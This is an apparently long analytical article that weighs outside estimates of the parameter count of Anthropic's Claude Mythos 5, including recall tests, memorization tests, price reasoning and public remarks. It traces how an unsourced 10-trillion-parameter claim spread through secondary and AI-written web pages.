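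Estimates of how much Anthropic has promised to spend vary with what they include. Forlini counts $542 billion to $567 billion in future computing and infrastructure. Tully gets $630 billion by adding up seven contracts for services and equipment, and reports that Anthropic can't cancel 70% of that amount, even if it doesn't use the capacity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the total at roughly $800 billion and expects the company to need more.

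## Estimating the model's undisclosed size from outside

Nesov estimated that Mythos 5 has 10 trillion parameters, based on the hardware Anthropic might have used. Other outsiders have tested how much the models have memorized, compared prices or, in Elon Musk's case, simply stated a number. Of these other approaches, only a test of obscure facts has produced an estimate for a Mythos-class model. It puts Claude Fable 5, and therefore Mythos 5, at about 3.5 trillion parameters, but the true figure could plausibly be three times higher or lower.

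### Counting the obscure facts a model knows

Better training can raise a model's test scores without making it larger, so Li, the chief scientist of the startup Pine AI, asked models for facts they can't work out by reasoning. For example, a model that knows the town of Eliot, Maine, was founded in 1810 must have stored that year. If the year could be any of about 500, storing it takes about 9 bits, since 2^9 is 512. Earlier research suggests that models store roughly 2 to 4 bits per parameter, so a model needs many parameters to store a large number of such facts.

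Li assembled 1,400 questions in seven tiers of 200. One question in the easiest tier is what the capital of Norway is, and one in the hardest is which country Tadekho Hill is in (Canada). About a quarter of the questions ask for a particular computer scientist's research field and one piece of their work.

Li sorted the questions into seven tiers by giving them to six models of increasing size, from one with 0.5 billion parameters up to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A question belongs in tier 5, for example, if the fifth model answers it correctly and the fourth doesn't. None of the six could answer the questions in tier 7. A model's score is its average percentage of correct answers across the tiers. A wrong answer and "I don't know" both count as zero.

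Li then fitted a line to the scores of 93 open models, whose sizes are public and range from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters:

score = 24.2 + 15.9 × log10(parameters in billions)

Each tenfold increase in size adds 15.9 points. The fit has an R² of 0.910, so size accounts for 91% of the variation in the scores.

New open models scored about the same on obscure facts as old ones of the same size, while scores on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test, rose by about 2 points a month for models of a given size. This is the best argument for estimating size from obscure facts instead of ordinary tests.

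For mixture-of-experts models, Li found that total parameter count predicts the score better than active parameter count (R² of 0.67 versus 0.41), so the estimates are for total parameters.

### From a score to a size

To estimate the size of a closed model, Li runs the formula backward:

parameters in billions = 10^((score − 24.2) / 15.9)

Fable 5 scored 80.5%. Subtracting 24.2 and dividing by 15.9 gives 3.54, and 10^3.54 is about 3,500 billion parameters, or 3.5 trillion. Opus 4.6 scored 75.1%, which gives about 1.6 trillion by the same formula. The estimate for Fable 5 is therefore about 2.2 times the estimate for Opus 4.6, which is 10^(5.4/15.9) for the 5.4-point gap in their scores.

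That Opus score is from a run with extended reasoning on. With it off, Opus 4.6 scored 73.5%, which raises the ratio to 2.8.

Li's 90% range extends a factor of 3.2 above and below each estimate, from 1.1 to 11.2 trillion parameters for Fable 5 and from 0.5 to 5.1 trillion for Opus 4.6. These ranges overlap so much that the scores alone don't establish that Fable 5 is larger. If the errors in the two estimates were independent, the 90% range for the ratio would run from about 0.4 to 11. They probably aren't fully independent, because both models come from the same company, so some errors would cancel out in the ratio.

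The estimate also applies only to the June model, since Li did not test Mythos Preview.

### Why Opus 4.8 appears to be tiny

The same formula estimates that Opus 4.8 has only 236 billion parameters. Taken literally, these estimates mean that Opus shrank by 85% between February and June and became smaller than Sonnet 5 (584 billion), which costs less.

Li attributes the low figure to refusals. Later Opus models more often say that they don't know, and the scoring treats this as ignorance. Li's results list how often each model was right and how often it was wrong, and the remainder is roughly how often it declined to answer:

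| Tier | Fable 5, right | Fable 5, declined | Opus 4.6, right | Opus 4.6, declined | Opus 4.8, right | Opus 4.8, declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 94% | 1% | 97% | 0% | 81% | 16% |
| 5 | 91% | 4% | 81% | 10% | 41% | 55% |
| 6 | 60% | 25% | 38% | 36% | 13% | 80% |
| 7 | 20% | 60% | 12% | 60% | 5% | 85% |

Opus 4.8 correctly answered about 90% of the tier 5 questions it attempted. It may well have been able to answer many of those it declined, but the test can't measure how many.

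Li therefore treats the estimates for cautious models as lower bounds. Fable 5 is much less affected than Opus 4.8, but it still declined a quarter of the questions in tier 6 and more than half in tier 7. On Li's line, a model with 10 trillion parameters would score 87.8%. To reach that score, Fable 5 would have to know the answers to about 57% of the questions it declined. Even this calculation favors the 10-trillion figure, because the open models on the line also declined questions and their scores aren't adjusted for it.

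Subtracting points for wrong answers favors models that decline to answer over models that guess. With penalties of a quarter of a point to two points per wrong answer, Li's estimate for Fable 5 rises to between 4.3 and 5.8 trillion parameters. Fitting the line only to mixture-of-experts models, without a penalty, gives 4.0 trillion.

### Whether another model answered for Fable

Anthropic's safeguards could also have lowered the score, because Opus 4.8 may have answered some of Li's questions in Fable 5's place. Most of the questions look harmless, but dozens concern computer security researchers, and a long series of automated questions could resemble an attempt to copy the model.

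The refusal rates limit how often this can have happened. In tier 5, Opus 4.8 declined about 55% of the questions and Fable 5 about 4%. Even if all of Fable's refusals in that tier came from Opus 4.8, Opus would have handled only about 7% of the questions (4/55).

If Opus 4.8 had answered 7% of the questions in every tier, Fable's own score would be about 1.5 points higher and the estimate would rise from 3.5 to about 4.3 trillion parameters. The real effect is probably smaller, because Fable presumably declined some questions itself. The fallback to Opus 4.8 therefore changes the estimate by much less than its existing uncertainty.

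### How reliable the recall estimate is

Li checked the method by leaving out each open model in turn, refitting the line to the rest, and estimating the size of the missing one. The estimate was within a factor of two for 72% of the models and within a factor of three for 86%.

Some estimates were far off. DeepSeek V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters but scored 74.8%, almost the same as Opus 4.6, so its estimated size is 1.5 trillion. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, but its estimate is 2.2 trillion with extended reasoning on and 181 billion with it off.

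Before fitting the line, Li excluded open models that refused an extreme number of questions or had lost knowledge in later training. Excluding them makes sense for fitting the line, but it probably makes the range too narrow for Claude models, which also refuse often.

The estimate for Fable 5 is also an extrapolation beyond the largest open model Li tested. Li had open models of only two sizes from 1 trillion parameters upward, the Kimi K2 family at about 1 trillion and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 1.6 trillion. Li did not test Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and would be a very useful addition.

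Li's first version, from April 2026, had much larger estimates, including 5.3 trillion parameters for Opus 4.6 and 9.7 trillion for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) reproduced the results in *Sanity-checking incompressible knowledge probes* and found two major problems.

One error was in the scoring. Li's first version subtracted a point for each wrong answer. Small models guess a lot, so their scores on the hard tiers should have been negative. Li's code raised those scores to zero, although the paper stated that it didn't. This flattened the line relating score to size, so each extra point at the top corresponded to a bigger increase in size.

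The other problem was that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong reference answers. For example, some asked about a researcher who shared a name with other researchers.

After Sturb and LawrenceC corrected both problems, the estimates fell to 1.4 trillion parameters for Opus 4.6 and 1.5 trillion for GPT-5.5. The line also fitted the open models less well, and the 90% range widened from a factor of 3.0 to 5.7 in each direction. They took the large drop as evidence that the estimates depend too much on scoring choices, and didn't present the new numbers as the true sizes.

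Li largely agreed, replying that AI tools had produced the paper, code and data in about four days, and conceded that the method "cannot reliably estimate the parameter counts of closed-source models". The revised version, which includes the Fable 5 estimate, has no penalty for wrong answers and leaves out 89 faulty questions.

The revision is a clear improvement, but the estimates still vary. With no penalty in the scoring rule, Li's reply put GPT-5.5 at 7.6 trillion parameters, and the revised paper puts it at 4.7 trillion.

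Counting obscure facts may also underestimate the size of the newest models. A commenter on the post by Sturb and LawrenceC doubted that teaching a model very rare facts has much commercial value compared with training it on generated text and practice tasks. If Anthropic used Fable 5's extra capacity mostly for skills such as coding, an estimate based on obscure facts would be too low.

### Finishing sentences from classic books

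Nikolić also measures memorization, but with famous texts. Almost every large model has been trained on many copies of *Hamlet*, the Bible and *Alice in Wonderland*. Larger models reproduce the exact wording more accurately. Given "be or not to be that is the", a model that has memorized the line will continue with "question".

Nikolić takes random fragments from 37 well-known texts, using 100 fragments of each of six lengths, from 4 to 24 words, per text. He asks the model for the next word in five differently worded requests, and counts the fragment as correct if any of the answers is right. He repeats this with four obscure recent texts to measure how well the model predicts ordinary writing that it probably hasn't memorized. The whole test takes 123,000 requests per model.

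For each text and length, Nikolić records the model's accuracy and how far it exceeds the accuracy on the obscure texts. This gives 444 numbers per model (37 × 6 × 2). A standard statistical technique, principal component analysis, combines them into a single index, z, chosen to capture as much of the difference between models as possible. Nikolić then fits a curve to 19 dense open models:

parameters in billions = 41.18 × e^(0.62z)

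The fit has an R² of 0.95. When Nikolić left out each model in turn, every estimate was within a factor of two of that model's true size. To get a cautious minimum, Nikolić halves the estimate.

A second test compares the model directly with each dense model and finds the largest one that the model consistently beats across the texts. The final lower bound is the higher of the two results.

Opus 4.6 has an index of about 4.9, which gives an estimate of 866 billion parameters and a lower bound of 433 billion. The direct comparison gives Sonnet 4.6 a lower bound of 405 billion. That comparison can't give any model a higher bound, because the largest dense models in the set have 405 billion parameters.

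Nikolić uses lower bounds for mixture-of-experts models because they don't fit the curve well. On 16 open models of this kind, the bounds ranged from 11% to 86% of the sizes Nikolić lists, but one of those sizes appears to be wrong. Nikolić gives WizardLM-2 8x22B 176 billion parameters, which is 8 times 22. Its developers built it on Mixtral 8x22B, which has 141 billion because the experts share some parameters. The bound for WizardLM-2, 151 billion, was therefore slightly too high, so the method failed on one model in 16.

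For the other 15, the bound was between 11% and 60% of the true size. If Opus 4.6 is similar, a bound of 433 billion parameters would mean a total of roughly 0.7 to 3.9 trillion. This is only a rough guide, since none of the test models had more than 1 trillion.

Results on the classic texts also support Li's explanation of the low scores. Sonnet 4 declined most of Li's harder questions, and its best score implies about 120 billion parameters, with a range extending to about 390 billion. Nikolić's lower bound for the same model is 405 billion. Nikolić asks for a single word and tells the model to guess if unsure, so a model's caution about facts affects the estimate much less.

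Nikolić did not test any Mythos-class model. The tests date from around May 2026, when only members of Project Glasswing could use Mythos Preview. The method requires turning off a model's extended reasoning. If Fable 5.2 allows this, repeating the tests on it would cost roughly $100 at list price and would still give only a minimum for its size.

### Inferring size from price

Before these tests, outsiders mostly estimated a model's size from its price, its speed and assumptions about the hardware. Li puts the uncertainty of these estimates at a factor of two or more.

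The cost of processing input depends mainly on active parameters. Fable 5 launched at twice the price of Opus 4.8, so if Anthropic earned the same margin on both and ran them equally efficiently, Fable 5 would have about twice as many active parameters. If the margins differ, the calculation becomes:

ratio of active parameters = ratio of prices × (1 − Fable's margin) / (1 − Opus's margin)

Suppose Anthropic keeps 80% of the $5 it charges per million input tokens on Opus 4.8, so that serving them costs $1. Fable 5's price is $10:

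| Margin on Fable 5 | Cost per million input tokens | Active parameters compared with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | $4 | 4 times as many |
| 80% | $2 | Twice as many |
| 90% | $1 | The same number |

All three rows are possible, because Anthropic hasn't published either margin.

Another problem is that the price ratio can change even when the larger model hasn't. It rose in September only because Anthropic launched a cheaper Opus.

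Comparisons over longer periods give even stranger results. If price tracked size, Fable 5 would be smaller than Opus 4.1, which cost more.

The price also provides almost no evidence for a total of 10 trillion parameters, or any other total, because total parameters barely affect the cost of processing input. The price ratio is weak evidence that the model has about twice as many active parameters as Opus.

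### Musk's figures for Sonnet and Opus

Elon Musk gave much more specific numbers in April 2026. According to an April 11 post by the blogger alby13 (2026), Musk said that Grok 4.20, a model from his company xAI with about 500 billion parameters, was half the size of Claude Sonnet and a tenth the size of Claude Opus. That would give Sonnet about 1 trillion parameters and Opus about 5 trillion.

Musk is a good source for the size of Grok, so his figure is a useful check on Li's method. Li estimates that Grok 4.20 has 689 billion parameters, about 1.4 times Musk's figure.

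Musk is a much weaker source for Claude. Alby13's account gives no explanation of how Musk knew the Claude figures. Musk might have heard them from former Anthropic employees or suppliers, but might also have been repeating an estimate from the internet. Musk also had a reason to emphasize the gap, since it made Grok look efficient for its size while xAI was training much larger models to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI.

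The remark doesn't include version numbers. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 were the newest at the time, but Opus versions may not all be the same size. Li compared the wrong answers that different models gave to rare questions, because copies of the same underlying model tend to make the same mistakes. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 gave the same wrong answer to only 9% of the 33 questions that both got wrong. Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did so on none of 15. The samples are small, but they suggest that Anthropic trained the three models separately, so their sizes could differ.

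Musk's figures also don't include Mythos, so estimating its size from them requires a further assumption about how much larger it is than Opus.

### Comparing the estimates

| Approach | What it estimates | Opus | Mythos-class model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure facts, revised version | Total parameters | 1.6 trillion for Opus 4.6 (0.5 to 5.1) | 3.5 trillion for Fable 5 (1.1 to 11.2) |
| Obscure facts, first version after outside corrections | Total parameters | 1.4 trillion for Opus 4.6 (0.2 to 8.0) | Not tested |
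| Classic texts | Minimum total parameters | 0.43 trillion for Opus 4.6 | Not tested |
| Price | Ratio of active parameters | Used as the baseline | Twice Opus 4.8, if margins are equal |
| Musk's remark | Total parameters, presumably | 5 trillion, version not given | No figure |
| Nesov's hardware calculation | Total parameters | 3 trillion for Opus 4 | 10 trillion for Mythos 5 |

The estimates agree more closely on how the new tier compares with Opus than on the size of either. Li's scores imply that Fable 5 is about 2.2 times as large as Opus 4.6, and its launch price was twice that of Opus 4.6. But Li's ratio is for total parameters and the price ratio is for active ones, and both are very uncertain, so the match could be a coincidence.

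Estimates of Opus's size range from 1.4 to 5 trillion parameters, and this range affects the estimate for the new tier more than the ratio between the tiers does. Doubling Li's figure for Opus 4.6 gives about 3 trillion, while doubling Musk's gives 10 trillion. Nesov has pointed out that Musk's figure fits Nesov's own estimate of 10 trillion for Mythos 5. That adds little support, because Musk's figure has no stated basis and Nesov's rests on assumptions about Anthropic's hardware.

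Musk's number for Sonnet is close to Li's estimate of 766 billion for Sonnet 4.6. His number for Opus is harder to reconcile with the other evidence because it makes Opus five times as large as Sonnet. Li's estimates make Opus 4.6 about twice as large as Sonnet 4.6, Nikolić's make it about one and a half times as large before the halving, and its price was 1.7 times as high.

Five trillion is also at the top of Li's range for Opus 4.6. If it were correct, Nikolić's lower bound would be less than 9% of the model's actual size, a smaller share than for any of the 16 open models. Musk's figure could still be right, but only if both tests had unusually large errors.

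A size of 10 trillion parameters falls within Li's range for Fable 5, near the top. On a logarithmic scale, it is about as far above Li's estimate as 1.2 trillion is below it. If the errors follow a bell curve, a model with Fable 5's score would have about a 7% chance of having 10 trillion parameters or more. Refusals raise that chance somewhat, and the lack of very large open models makes the whole range less certain. The recall test therefore can't confirm or rule out a 10-trillion-parameter Mythos 5, but it fits a model of 3 or 4 trillion better.

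## The claim of a 10-trillion-parameter "Claude Mythos 5" and how it spread

Within hours of the March leak, people online were saying that Mythos had 10 trillion parameters, before Nesov published a calculation that reached the same number. They soon attached the figure to a "Claude Mythos 5", a name Anthropic did not use until June. Nobody who repeated the claim in March named a source who could have known the model's size.

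### The Geeky Gadgets article

By March 28, two days after the leak, the technology site Geeky Gadgets had published a roundup of the week's AI news. It led with Anthropic's "newly unveiled Claude Mythos 5" and its "staggering 10-trillion parameters". The site named only one source, the YouTube channel World of AI, and did not attribute the number to Anthropic, a leaked document or anyone with knowledge of the model.

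The article matches Nolan's account of the leaked draft on some points and departs from it on others:

| Subject | The draft, as Nolan reported it | Geeky Gadgets |
|---|---|---|
| How the news came out | Anthropic left a draft in a public data store | Anthropic "unveiled" the model |
| Name | Claude Mythos, also Capybara | Claude Mythos 5 |
| Capybara | A tier above Opus, apparently the same model as Mythos | "Capabara", a separate model between Opus and Mythos |
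| Size | Larger than the Opus models | 10 trillion parameters |
| Strengths | Coding, academic reasoning and cybersecurity | The same three |
| Release | Early access, with cyber defenders first | In phases, to prevent misuse |

The three strengths and the cautious release must come from the leak, directly or indirectly, although Geeky Gadgets never mentions a leak. Nolan's account doesn't include the parameter count or the "5".

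Mistaking Capybara for a second model was understandable. On March 27, The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) reported that two versions of the draft had apparently surfaced online. They were identical except that one called the model Mythos and the other Capybara, and even the Capybara version had "Claude Mythos" in its subtitle. This supports the explanation that Anthropic was choosing between two names for one model. The Decoder mentions no parameter count in either version.

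### The video behind the article

The title of the World of AI video begins "Claude Mythos 5: Most Powerful Model Ever!" and then lists other topics. About two and a half of the video's twelve and a half minutes are on Mythos. *Claude Mythos Leak Signals 10T Param Frontier*, an AI-written summary, reproduces the video's description with its links. For several topics, the description links to posts by the organization responsible, such as Google DeepMind, but for Mythos it links to a page on a general web-hosting service. The description has no link to Anthropic or Fortune.

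Geeky Gadgets probably worked from a transcript of the video. Its article and the AI-written summary both misspell Capybara as "Capabara" and Voxtral, a speech model from the French company Mistral, as "Boxrol". The video's description spells both names correctly, so the errors seem to come from speech-to-text software. A second machine-written summary, ChatYT's *Claude Mythos 5*, also has "Boxrol", and calls Anthropic "Enthropic".

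If so, the article is a written version of the video and doesn't count as a second report. Both summaries connect the 10 trillion parameters to the leak, and ChatYT's says outright that the leak "is claiming" this number. Neither identifies a passage in the draft that contains it.

### The first few days

World of AI was not the first to use the number either. solomonneas.dev's *Claude Mythos*, a blog post from about the end of March, quotes the Substack writer Stephen Fitzpatrick as saying that within hours of Fortune's story, people were sharing "ten trillion parameters" and "ten billion dollars to train" alongside details that Fortune had actually reported. Fitzpatrick called both numbers unconfirmed. It is unclear who posted them first.

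The claimed $10 billion training cost is hard to believe. It is more than twice what Anthropic reportedly spent on all its training in 2025, and the company's staff were already using an early version of the model by late February 2026. The parameter count could still be right, since it might have had a different origin. But the two numbers circulated together, so the doubtful cost makes the parameter count look less like inside information.

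The name "Mythos 5" goes back at least to the video. Fitzpatrick mentions the parameters and the cost in describing the first few hours, but not the "5", so the name and the parameter count may have started separately.

An AI-written news item then presented the claim as part of the leak. Smith's *Leaked Details Reveal Anthropic's 'Claude Mythos 5' as 10-Trillion Parameter Model* reported that the exposed files revealed "a massive 10-trillion parameter architecture". The page is labeled "AI-Generated", "Breakthrough" and "Single Source", and that source is the World of AI video.

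Some writers doubted the claim immediately. On March 28, AInauten News, in *Anthropic Claude Mythos AI World's Newest Obsession a 10-Trillion Parameter* (2026), summarized the Geeky Gadgets article and noted that no announcement, press release or technical paper supported it. AInauten News suspected clickbait and advised readers to check whether such stories had a primary source. It overstated its case slightly by writing that Anthropic had made no public statement about any such model, since the company had told Fortune two days earlier that it was testing one. But Anthropic had not confirmed the name or given a size, so the objection was sound. The AInauten News headline still repeated the 10-trillion figure without any sign of doubt.

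solomonneas.dev came to the same conclusion after checking Fortune's reporting and Anthropic's statements, and advised readers to treat the number as unverified.

### April and May: reviews, prices and test results

On April 7, Anthropic released the model from the leak as Claude Mythos Preview. The name had no "5", and the company still gave no parameter count. Writers kept using the name "Mythos 5" and the 10-trillion figure, and some added details.

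Paramkusham (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 Review*, published a long review dated April 8 of a model that ordinary customers could not use. Paramkusham acknowledged that Anthropic had not confirmed the 10 trillion parameters but attributed them to "corroborated reports and leaked internal documents". The review then used the number to predict a price of $50 to $100 or more per million input tokens. Anthropic had announced a price of $25 the day before. (The review also places the leak "five weeks ago", when it had been 13 days, so some of the text may be newer than its date.)

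AI Magicx's *Claude Mythos 5* went much further, describing the model as publicly accessible and giving programmers an ID for it. It also reported side-by-side tests against GPT-5.4, including one on a program of about 80,000 lines. The page has no date, but its prices are for April 2026, when only selected organizations could use any Mythos model.

Some of its claims are easy to check against what Anthropic had published about models already on sale. AI Magicx lists Opus 4.6 at $15/$75, three times the real price, a mistake Paramkusham also made. AI Magicx also gives Opus 4.6 a score of 78.2% on GPQA Diamond, where Anthropic reported 91.3%. Differences in test setup can move a score by a few points, but 13 points is a lot. The article's figures for an unreleased model deserve very little trust when it is this unreliable about one on general sale.

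Other pages reported the rumor as confirmed. In *Claude Mythos 5*, an article for the online school Coderhouse, Patiño called Mythos 5 the first language model of that scale "confirmed by its creator". Patiño also dated the leak to the end of April, a month late, and compared the model with "Claude 3.7 Opus", which never existed.

PixelMind AI's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* carries the label "Fortune" but gives a figure of 10 trillion parameters, which does not appear in Fortune's reports on the leak. It also describes "Capabara" as a lightweight companion to Mythos 5. Anthropic had used the name for a tier above Opus, and Geeky Gadgets had used it for a model between Opus and Mythos.

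A second page from PixelMind AI calls Mythos 5 the first "publicly acknowledged" model with 10 trillion parameters and estimates that it cost $5 billion to $15 billion to train. The rumored $10 billion is the midpoint of that range, but the page doesn't explain the basis for its estimate.

| Added detail | Who published it | What Anthropic published in April |
|---|---|---|
| List price of $30/$150 | AI Magicx | $25/$125 for Mythos Preview |
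| About 20 messages a day for Claude Pro subscribers | AI Magicx | Access through Project Glasswing only |
| 86.7% on GPQA Diamond | AI Magicx | 94.5% for Mythos Preview |
| Training cost of $5 billion to $15 billion | PixelMind AI | No figure |
| Company confirmation of 10 trillion parameters | Patiño | No parameter count |

Bowling (2026) was more careful than some writers in this period. On May 2, in *Claude Mythos 5*, Bowling accurately told small-business owners that the number came from "post-leak speculation in secondary coverage" and that Anthropic had not confirmed it. But Bowling also put the 10 trillion figure in the headline and, by the end of the article, referred to techniques "battle-tested at 10 trillion parameters today". A reader who skipped the caveat in the middle would have taken the number as fact.

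### The 800 billion to 1.2 trillion active parameters

Several of these pages also report that Mythos 5 uses 800 billion to 1.2 trillion parameters for each token. The range makes the claim sound more technical, because it implies that someone has studied the model's architecture. AI Magicx attributes it to unnamed "independent researchers" who worked from the model's speed and computing needs.

The two ends of the range match the two figures for active parameters in Nesov's April comment. This may be a coincidence, since none of the pages mentions Nesov, and AI Magicx's article has no exact date and could have appeared before the comment.

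If the active-parameter range does come from Nesov, it is a calculation of what Anthropic could sensibly have trained and is not based on any speed measurements. The range and Nesov's estimate would then be the same piece of evidence, and a reader who treated them as independent would be counting it twice.

AlgeriaTech's *A New Scaling Tier for Frontier Models* uses real results to support an invented explanation. It repeats the range for active parameters and adds that Anthropic built groups of experts specially for cybersecurity, academic research and software engineering, a claim AI Magicx also makes. It then lists Mythos Preview's scores, such as 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, as a visible "consequence" of this design. The scores are genuine, but Anthropic hasn't disclosed the architecture, and it can't be inferred from test scores.

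### Why the claim was easy to believe

Most of the details reported alongside the 10-trillion-parameter figure were true. There had been a leak, the model was called Mythos, Anthropic had described it as larger than Opus, and it was expensive to run. Anyone who checked these details would have found good sources for them and might reasonably have trusted the figure too, although a model can be larger than Opus without having 10 trillion parameters.

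A very large model also seemed to explain the other facts. If Anthropic had made a model too expensive and too capable to release, 10 trillion parameters sounded about right. The number could have started as someone's guess at an explanation and later been repeated as fact, though there is no record of this.

As the number was repeated, it began to look confirmed. Geeky Gadgets and Smith both name the same video as their source, and the two machine-written pages summarize that video, so these four pages provide no more evidence than the video does. Paramkusham's "corroborated reports" would be good evidence if several people had learned the number separately. Paramkusham lists six references, including Fortune and CNN, and only one has the 10 trillion parameters in its title.

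Axios' *We're waiting for AI models like they're Taylor Swift albums* (2026) describes how such rumors usually travel on the social network X. A post might start with an account known for leaks that has 34,000 followers. A news-gathering account with 130,000 followers picks it up, and then a writer, investor or chief executive adds some speculation. The audience grows at each step, even if nobody has learned anything new about the model. Axios was writing in August about later models, so the Mythos claim may have taken a different route, but it probably spread for similar reasons.

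### Musk's 10-trillion-parameter model

alby13's *Hyper Scaling AI Large Language Models* (2026) reports that on April 8, Elon Musk listed seven models in training at his company's Colossus 2 data center. One was for generating images and video. The other six were versions of Grok, two with 1 trillion parameters, two with 1.5 trillion, one with 6 trillion and one with 10 trillion, the same size claimed for Claude Mythos 5.

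Musk added that there was "some catching up to do", which some readers took as a comparison with Mythos. Band Protocol's *Elon Musk SpaceXAI Colossus 2* collects posts on the announcement. The writer of one post thought Musk was training the largest model "to beat anthropic" and would have a "mythos-level model" in about four months. The writer put the cost at $1.5 billion or more. Two weeks earlier, people had been sharing a figure of $10 billion for a Mythos of the same size.

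Musk's list makes the claim a little more plausible, because it shows that at least one leading company thought a model of that size was worth training. But a Grok model with 10 trillion parameters doesn't show that Mythos is the same size. Musk might have needed a larger model to match Anthropic's, or might have been trying to surpass it. The list also can't be the source of the March claim, since it appeared 13 days after the leak.

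### Anthropic releases a real Mythos 5

On June 9, Anthropic released a model called Claude Mythos 5. The writers who had used that name since March were at least partly right, which deserves some weight. If they had correctly predicted an unlikely name, they might have had a source inside the company who might also have known the model's size.

The name was plausible, though, since Anthropic's newest models in March were versions 4.5 and 4.6, and 5 was an obvious next number. The AI-written summary of the World of AI video also mentions rumors of an Opus 5 and a Sonnet 5. Patiño said the number marked the fifth generation of Claude, which is close to how Anthropic later described its generation-5 models.

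A correct name is weaker evidence of inside knowledge if it was easy to guess. Suppose a person with inside knowledge had a 90% chance of getting the name right, and an outsider had a 50% chance. A correct name then multiplies the odds that the person had inside knowledge by 1.8 (90/50), which would raise a prior probability of 5% to about 9%. If an outsider had only a 5% chance of guessing the name, the same prior would rise to almost 50%. These percentages are only illustrative, but an outsider's chance of guessing "Claude Mythos 5" seems much closer to 50% than to 5%.

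Other people guessed at different names, and with enough guesses, some will be right by chance. According to Axios, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis theorized in August that Anthropic had already trained a "Mythos 2" and was using it to train a "Mythos 3".

The claim also concerned a different model. In March, writers were describing the model that Anthropic released as Claude Mythos Preview, and the June model was a new one. "Mythos 5" was therefore the wrong name for the model they described, and a confirmed size for the June model wouldn't show that they were right about the earlier one.

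Because of the shared name, someone who now looks up the size of Claude Mythos 5 can find pages from March and April that seem to describe the product Anthropic released in June. Those pages were written at least several weeks before the product existed under that name.

### Later estimates of about 10 trillion

Nesov's estimate of 10 trillion parameters for Mythos 5 is much better than the March claim because Nesov gives reasoning that others can check. The Geeky Gadgets article contains no comparable reasoning.

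But the earlier claim had no source, and a later estimate can't give it one. Suppose a friend glances at a jar and says it holds 1,000 coins, and someone else later measures the jar and calculates that it holds about 1,000. The measurement is a reason to believe the number, but not to think the friend had counted the coins. The friend's remark also doesn't make the measurement more accurate.

The agreement is also less striking than it looks. Nesov began with a range, and the single figure of 10 trillion depends on a disputed assumption about the share of parameters that are active. Nesov also made the estimate after the claim had spread and Musk had announced a Grok model of that size. Nothing suggests that Nesov started from either, but 10 trillion was already a familiar number, and people are less likely to question the assumptions behind a familiar result.

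Citing only the estimate that agrees with the 10-trillion-parameter claim would also be unfair, because Li's test of obscure facts points to about 3.5 trillion.

### Unsupported, but not shown to be false

The pages make claims about the model's size and about where the number came from, and the evidence on the two is quite different.

Anthropic hasn't published the model's size, and neither the hardware calculations nor the memory tests rule out 10 trillion parameters. The people who spread that number had no source for it, but it could still be correct.

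The claims about where the number came from are much weaker. Patiño is wrong that Anthropic confirmed it. The spokesperson's statement to Fortune didn't mention size, and the company has published no parameter count since. Smith says the leaked files revealed the number, but the reports by Nolan and The Decoder, which describe the draft in detail, don't support this. Another of the nearly 3,000 files in the data store could in principle have contained it, but nobody who reviewed the files has reported this, and it would have been a major part of the story.

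An earlier rumor about OpenAI's GPT-4 had a better source but was still misleading. The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4* describes how its writer helped spread the claim that the model would have 100 trillion parameters. The claim came from Andrew Feldman, chief executive of the chip company Cerebras, who told Wired in 2021 that he had heard it from OpenAI. Feldman said "about" 100 trillion and expected the model to take several years. The writer then published a headline stating that GPT-4 "will have" 100 trillion.

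OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, denied the number soon afterward. The writer published a correction in April 2022 and added a notice to the original article, but the claim spread most widely after ChatGPT came out later that year. Two images comparing GPT-4 with its predecessor together got 5 million views on Twitter.

Feldman was at least a named person who had spoken to the company, and nobody has identified a comparable source for the claim that Mythos has 10 trillion parameters. But outsiders consider 10 trillion technically possible for Anthropic, so this claim, unlike the GPT-4 one, could still prove correct. Until someone with access to the model gives a figure, the March claim is no reason to prefer 10 trillion over 3 or 5 trillion.
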